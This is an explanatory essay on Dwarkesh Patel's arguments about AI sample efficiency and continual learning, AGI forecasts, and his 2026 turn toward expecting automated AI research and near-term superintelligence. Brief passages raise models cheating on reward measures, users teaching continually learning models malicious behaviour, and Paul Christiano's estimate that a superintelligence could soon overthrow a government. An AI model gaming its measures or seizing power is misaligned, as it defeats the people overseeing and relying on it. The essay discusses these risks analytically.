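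One objection is that bigger models learn more from the same data, and the brain is still bigger than any model. It has about 100 trillion synapses, against Patel's rough figure of 5 trillion weights for a leading model. He answered with a formula from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which predicts a model's error (its loss, L) from its number of weights, N, and its number of training tokens, D:

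L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model can remove. The term with N is the penalty for having a small model, and the term with D is the penalty for having little data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so on a fixed budget a 1% larger model must train on about 1% less data. The penalty for size then falls by α% of itself and the penalty for data rises by β% of itself. At the best split, the two changes cancel out:

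α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

The penalty for size is therefore β/α times the penalty for data, and together they equal (1 + β/α) · B/D^β. If the model becomes infinitely large, the penalty for size disappears. The data can then shrink to a smaller amount, D′, until its penalty alone equals the old total:

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) · B/D^β, so D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The Chinchilla study's values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, give about 8.5, which Patel rounded to 10. Setting both exponents to 0.3 gives 10, so the result does not depend much on their exact values. Companies often train models on more data than the best split requires, which raises the possible reduction in data slightly, to about 12-fold for Llama 3 70B with the study's constants. With the 8.5-fold reduction, an infinitely large model would narrow a 50,000-fold gap to about 6,000-fold. The calculation shows that size alone will not close the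 gap, but it does not rule out a better learning method, because the formula describes only one way of training networks on text.

Patel also answered the objection that evolution did the pre-training for people. He argued that the genome has no room for a trained brain, since it is about three gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, while a leading model's weights take up terabytes. He thought evolution had more likely found good settings and goals for learning, and that the learning itself still happened within a lifetime. He added that an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, whereas a fully pre-trained model still needs examples from hundreds of experts for each new skill.

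People also take in sights and sounds. Including these, Patel estimated that a person receives tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which would shrink the gap with models to between a hundredfold and ten-thousandfold. He answered that blind and deaf people miss much of this data and are no less intelligent. That reply is incomplete, because a person who lacks one sense still has the others. The comparison is also unfair to models because their trillions of tokens teach them more subjects and languages than any person knows. Both points make the millionfold figure seem too high, but neither explains why a model needs so many examples to learn one extra skill.

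The strongest objection to the millionfold figure is that training happens once and serves billions of sessions, so what matters is how fast a model learns within a session. Patel agreed that wasteful training could be worthwhile for common tasks, and that learning within a session was improving. But he replied that a model loses this efficiency as soon as developers try to make the learning permanent, because updating the weights takes far more data than one session provides. The figure is therefore useful as a warning about how hard it is to make learning permanent, though it is a poor measure of how quickly a model learns within a session.

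He also suggested that a model could get around the gap by building a simulation of its user's work and practising in it, which he called dreaming. EfficientZero, an earlier game-playing system, could probably beat a human novice at an unfamiliar Atari game after each had played for two hours, because it played dozens of simulated games for each real step. Patel considered this approach much more speculative for office work, which is far harder to simulate than a game.

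### Why computer use lagged behind code

Patel also used poor sample efficiency as a new explanation for slow progress on computer use. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains models on tasks whose results can be checked. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains that a model may have to produce thousands or even millions of tokens to get one bit of information, which is whether it succeeded. RLVR therefore needs a great many attempts at each task. Developers can arrange this for coding by giving a thousand agents identical copies of a program with a missing feature and reinforcing the attempts that pass the tests.

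Computer use is just as easy to check, since a developer can see whether the parcel was ordered. But a developer can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build replicas of Gmail, Slack and other common software, but in June 2026 this still took a lot of human labour. Patel concluded that a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable. The researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), had similarly written that a model can practise a task if it can start over, make many attempts and receive a reward.

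Patel named other causes too, including the scarcity of good visual data, so repeatability may not be the main one. His explanation implies that computer use should improve quickly once AI can write accurate replicas itself. He expected this to happen. He saw no such remedy for starting a business, winning a court case or running an election campaign. These take months or years, and nobody can rerun them a thousand times to find out which decision mattered. He concluded that a model can learn such work only if it can learn from a few real attempts.

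### The forecasts so far

Patel credited Douglas and Bricken with forecasting reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026. That forecast looks wrong for long jobs such as a full tax return. In June 2026 Patel was still asking why progress was so slow. 张 reports that in September O'Neill thought an AI that could carry out month-long office projects was about a year away if it could use software through interfaces built for programs, and about two years away if it had to use a browser. Such projects are harder than a tax return, but the extra year shows that he still saw the browser as an obstacle. Neither man's comments settle whether Douglas was right in his more confident forecast about simple tasks such as expense reports.

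Transformer also quotes Douglas's prediction that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. With less than four weeks of the year left, he was almost certainly wrong. In September O'Neill still listed continual learning among AI's general weaknesses, and the three researchers in the discussion thought the problem would be solved only when new versions of a model arrived every hour or so. Amodei had said in August 2025 that Anthropic had "some evidence" that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". He set no deadline that could be missed, but nothing companies have released so far supports his claim.

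Patel did better with his own forecast for 2026, that laboratories would release something they called continual learning. He was right about the direction, since Cursor's five-hour updates and Microsoft's training on company data are the sort of partial first version he had in mind, but these two products do not meet the forecast's exact wording. Cursor calls its method "real-time RL", and Dotson's article on Microsoft refers to "learning loops", although the podcast Latent Space has described Cursor as well placed for continual learning.

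Several other forecasts are not yet due:

| Forecast | Made by | Due |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can step into a white-collar job (very likely) | Douglas, May 2025 | May 2027 |
| Agents that work beside a user for a week, after which the model absorbs the lessons into its weights (a sketch, without odds) | Patel, June 2026 | End of 2027 |
| An AI that does a small business's taxes from start to finish (even odds) | Patel, June 2025 | 2028 |
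| More demand for human software engineers than in mid-2026 | Patel, June 2026 | 2028 |
| Continual learning (even odds) | Kokotajlo, June 2025 | End of 2028 |
| An AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does (even odds) | Patel, June 2025 | 2032 |

An agent might pass the tax test without being very good at using a computer through its screen. In an advertisement within the first June 2026 essay, Patel said his bank's AI feature could already send invoices and sort expenses within the bank's own software. Such features would do part of the job, but they would not search other companies' websites for missing receipts.

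Nobody will be able to tell whether Patel or Bricken was right about white-collar jobs, because both were predicting what would happen if AI progress stopped in mid-2025. Progress continued, so any jobs that AI takes over from now on will reflect better models as well as wider use of the old ones.

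## The essay's influence and Patel's change of forecast in 2026

### A popular essay and a run of interviews

Patel's June 2025 essay quickly found a large audience. It had 1,153 likes by late June, and in March 2026 it was the most liked post on his site, Dwarkesh Podcast, with 1,454. The next most liked, his notes on China, had 919. A newsletter that reposted the essay praised its "clear-eyed, first-hand account" of AI. People in the field soon associated the argument with Patel, and Lambert named him in the title of his reply.

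Patel's interviews may have spread the argument more widely than the essay did. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin recalled that "a series of Dwarkesh Patel interviews" had dominated thinking inside the industry in October 2025. Wiblin summarized the interviews as being about how AI could not do significant jobs until it became a hundred times more reliable, developed continual learning or improved in some other major way. Patel published his interview with Andrej Karpathy, "AGI is still a decade away", on 17 October. Karpathy called the remaining problems tractable but difficult.

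In an interview that followed on 25 November, Ilya Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Mowshowitz reported in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever* that Sutskever also agreed with Patel about the importance of continual learning. Sutskever pictured a superintelligence as a mind that goes out and learns various jobs, rather than a finished one. Both interviews came out after the essay, so Patel did not take his argument from them, but they do not independently confirm it because he chose the guests and raised the subject.

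### How much longer the timelines became

Timelines lengthened less than the talk about them suggested. Patel wrote that his experience with the tools had extended his timelines, but he gave no earlier date for comparison. His 2032 date for human-like learning was only four years later than Kokotajlo's date and close to Greenblatt's forecast. Mowshowitz complained in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that it was crazy for the mood to change so much when "objectively nothing has happened". He thought people were now calling a forecast long that they would earlier have called short.

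Greenblatt also pushed back his own forecast in 2025, and he explained why that August in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He relied on a measure from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, which estimates how long a person would need for the software tasks that a model completes half the time. Greenblatt had thought that very fast progress might bring models to eight-hour tasks by August 2025, but they fell short. The task length was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024, and he had thought a larger speed-up plausible. He cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from about 50% to 45%.

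Greenblatt adjusted his estimates by a few points after models missed a figure he had in mind, whereas Patel generalised from a hundred hours with his own tools. Greenblatt's method was better, but models soon exceeded his forecast too. He expected the length of tasks they could complete to double every 170 days and reach two weeks around the start of 2028, which implies about nine working hours in July 2026. By then, according to Wiblin, the best models often completed tasks of 12 to 24 hours.

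The mood had already reversed in December 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5, and tens of thousands of programmers found they could leave it to do substantial projects on its own. Karpathy, who had called agents "slop" in October, wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". Wiblin saw no progress on continual learning that would explain the change. He thought more data and computing power had made mistakes at each step rare enough for models to complete long chains of steps.

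This supports Greenblatt's view that confusion had been holding agents back more than forgetting. It is weaker evidence against Patel's claim about whole jobs, because METR's comparison leaves out most of what employees learn at work. The people whose times it uses are new to the software, and Wiblin noted that someone who knew it well might need only a tenth of the time in some cases.

### What Patel expected continual learning to change

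Better agents did not at first change Patel's forecast. In December 2025 he expected AGI within a decade or two. Looking back in November 2026, he thought that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. In his August 2026 essay, *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he repeated that AI cannot do whole jobs as well as people if it can only write notes to itself between sessions. He also retold the saxophone story, but in this version the students write the notes for one another, as agents do, and the last student still can't play.

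Most of the August essay is about what would happen once models could learn on the job. Regulators could no longer rely on testing a model before release if its weights changed every day, so Patel preferred monthly or quarterly inspections. Laboratories would have to keep a model well behaved as it changed and stop users from teaching it malicious behavior. They would also want to release their best models sooner. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for four months before the public could, and a company whose models learned from use would lose four months of experience by waiting that long. Customers would find it hard to switch suppliers, because they would lose a model that had spent months learning about their firm.

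Patel also considered who could afford a private version of a model. A chip can process many requests at once, but it does so efficiently only if they all use the same weights. He estimated that a model such as DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous sequences of text to make full use of its hardware. A large company's staff and agents could generate that much traffic. A private version for a single user might need a hundred times as much computation for each request. LoRA-style add-ons to shared weights would avoid this extra computation if they could hold enough of what the model learns. If they can't, a business as small as Patel's would be among the last to get the AI video editor he wants.

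### Why mathematics changed his forecast

On 13 November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was a couple of years away, or possibly a couple of months. He expected automated research to fit so much progress into a single year that superintelligence would follow by 2030, and "plausibly as early as next year". He called this a wild claim and said he had not believed it a couple of months before.

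His argument starts from AI's rapid progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 AI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow in 88 hours. Toby Ord had objected that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does. Mathematicians care about an obscure conjecture mainly because work on it may lead to new concepts. An AI laboratory wants to know whether a new training recipe works better, so testing a huge number of small ideas would be far more valuable there than in mathematics.

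His example was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Researchers had already identified attention, a way to pass information across long sequences, before the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Sholto Douglas had told Patel how somebody could have invented it two years sooner. Patel thought AI was well suited to finding such combinations because of its persistence and its knowledge of neighbouring fields.

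AI must also be able to tell whether an idea has worked. The researcher Cindy Wu objected that turning a fuzzy goal into a measure that a model can't cheat is most of the work of building AGI. Patel gave examples of such measures on 24 November in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. In pre-training, researchers already measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen. They could also measure how many open mathematical problems a model solves, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how fast a model trained only on writing up to 1700 works out general relativity.

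The video-game measure matters most for his older argument because it lets a laboratory score and improve learning itself. But a game gives a result in hours, while Patel's ideal video editor would take six months to show what it had learned. In June 2026 he had argued that AI learns best from tasks it can repeat cheaply many times. Small AI research experiments meet that condition, but a full training run takes weeks or months.

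### The evidence from inside Anthropic

Patel also cited signs that AI was already speeding up research. Among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest 10% of users increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. The OpenAI figure measures how much researchers use the agents, not how much they benefit from them, and the Anthropic figure depends on what the company counts as leading.

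Patel's best evidence came from outside the companies, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's team spent 11 weeks on the assessment. They studied internal performance data on released and unreleased models, along with computing and staffing figures, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

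The doubling is a rough figure. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. Including other laboratories' models gave 1.4 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. Most of the tasks also had clear answers, unlike much of the work that Patel's editors do.

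### What he kept and what he gave up

Patel still thought that models lacked the ability to learn on the job. A reader who used AI at work and wasn't seeing anything like what the essay described asked whether Patel had "a real job". Patel replied that he had been arguing for a year and a half that models' missing learning abilities made them less productive. He called it "totally wrong" to conclude that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. He thought that models were still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 was still a narrow system that couldn't edit his videos.

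Patel still thought that AI models could not learn on the job, but he no longer believed that this would delay AGI. He pointed out that GPT-6 could do basically everything far better than GPT-3. If AI that was good at research could fit that much progress into one year, he expected the next systems to be as generally capable as people and soon better.

The order of events in his forecast had also changed. In June 2025 he expected learning on the job to come first and lead to superintelligence. Now he expected AI to automate AI research first, and that research to produce general ability. He had dismissed that plan in December 2025 because the automated researchers would lack a child's ability to learn. The mathematical results answer part of his objection, because they show that models that don't learn as people do can still solve problems that experts had worked on for decades without success.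 They don't show that such models can invent a new way of learning. That task is harder to state than a conjecture, and a solution takes longer to test properly.

### Evidence or company

Patel said he changed his mind because he had been watching AI's progress in fields with checkable results and debating people on and off the podcast. He published some of those conversations. On 11 September 2026 he released the three researchers' discussion of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Six days later, in *Noam Brown*, Patel (2026) and an OpenAI researcher discussed what the progress in mathematics implied for automated AI research. The implications of that progress became the central argument of his essay two months later. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, worked with him on significant parts of the essay.

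Another guest that November, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, was more alarmed than Patel. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano gave a one in three chance that within a year there could be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government.

Many other people moved in the same direction. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, wrote that many people in AI and AI safety had "coalesced" around the view that superintelligence is imminent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of these changes but thought many should have come months earlier. He asked what people had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to find. Karthik Tadepalli, who had written an explainer of METR's report, called people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric"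 in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). Some people had posted that they felt physically ill when the report came out.

None of this proves herding. People who read the same report will shift their views in the same direction even if they never speak to one another, and Patel's guests know things about AI research that he could not easily find out alone. METR's report may have strengthened Patel's new view, but it can't have started the change, because METR published it only eight days before his essay, near the end of the three months in which he says he changed his mind.

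He also changed his forecast before models had passed either of the tests he set in June 2025, doing a tax return and learning on the job as a person does. He had found an argument that made those tests less important. That can be a good reason to change one's mind, but an outsider can't tell how much the mathematical results persuaded him and how much his friends and guests did. His forecast went from at least the better part of a decade to a little over three years, a smaller shift than the word "superintelligence" makes it sound.

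### Whether faster research leads to general ability

Tadepalli was replying to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, but his main objection also applies to Patel. METR's report is evidence about the automation of AI research, so it is no reason to change one's mind if one doubts that such automation will produce AI that beats experts in other fields, perhaps because data from those fields is scarce. Tadepalli found that doubt plausible but had not studied it closely.

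He also thought that METR had given AI too much credit for the speed-up at Anthropic. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in compute for experiments. A company has good reason to give its researchers more compute for experiments when they become more productive. Anthropic's staff had reported in informal polls that AI made them up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculated that even with a sevenfold gain, Anthropic would do better to fire 98% of its researchers than to give up its best models.

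OpenAI's researchers gave much more modest answers. The median researcher there would give up 40% of the team's headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli took this to imply that people worked about 1.3 times faster, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%. The comparison understates AI's total contribution, because GPT-5.2 was already a useful assistant. Tadepalli expected the true effect to be only slightly higher.

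Lambert published his doubts in October, before Patel's essay. He agreed that much of AI engineering is easy to check, since a developer can measure how fast a chip trains a model or what each answer costs. He expected AI to become superhuman at this work within a few years and to make models much cheaper to run. But he thought the models might still not be superhuman at anything economically valuable outside mathematics and coding.

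Patel responds to such doubts by arguing that advances in AI tend to be general. Researchers invented the transformer to improve machine translation, and it proved good at generating text and images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding, and those models are now useful in many fields. These precedents are good evidence that a better learning algorithm would spread quickly, but weaker evidence that AI will find one, since neither advance enabled models to retain what they learn on the job.

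Wu had also raised the problem of data. Patel agreed that data mattered and had paid for a study of it with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. They compared public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering and synthetic text. Human machine-learning researchers can do that work without expertise in other fields, so Patel expected AI systems doing research to manage it too. The study leaves out the later stages of training, where laboratories still depend on outside experts.

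Forethought, a research organisation, gives a fuller answer in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), which Patel commented on before publication. Forethought accepts that today's methods would need a huge amount of data to automate every job, but expects automated researchers to find a method that learns from as little data as a person does. AlphaZero, a method for training networks, can master both chess and Go, even though a network trained to play chess can't play Go. A method developed on digital tasks might likewise work in an office or a factory. A thousand people in each occupation could then record their work for four months, which would supply more than 300 years of experience for each occupation.

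Forethought would be surprised if a lack of data made the intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. It guesses that AI would then learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year. Both figures are judgements that start from the point at which AI matches people at AI research, and Forethought concedes that a lack of data might significantly delay that point. It also expects AI to take longer to learn skills specific to one role, because it would have to shadow the one person who has them. Skills of this kind first made Patel doubt that AGI was close.

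Computing power is a separate obstacle. Some new methods work better in larger training runs, and Forethought thinks this "could very plausibly block" an explosion driven by software alone. Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, raised a similar doubt in the debate that Patel published on 27 November. He questioned whether AI with fixed computing power and little new real-world data could keep improving itself over many orders of magnitude. In his introduction, Patel gives Erdil's odds of an intelligence explosion before 2029 as about 20%, though Erdil said 10–20% in the conversation. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

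Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027, and expected weaknesses such as models' need for so much data to "melt away" soon afterwards. Erdil made a more modest prediction for 2027, that AI would be able to beat any video game on the online shop Steam. An AI that can do so with no more practice than a person needs will have passed one of the tests of learning that Patel proposed.
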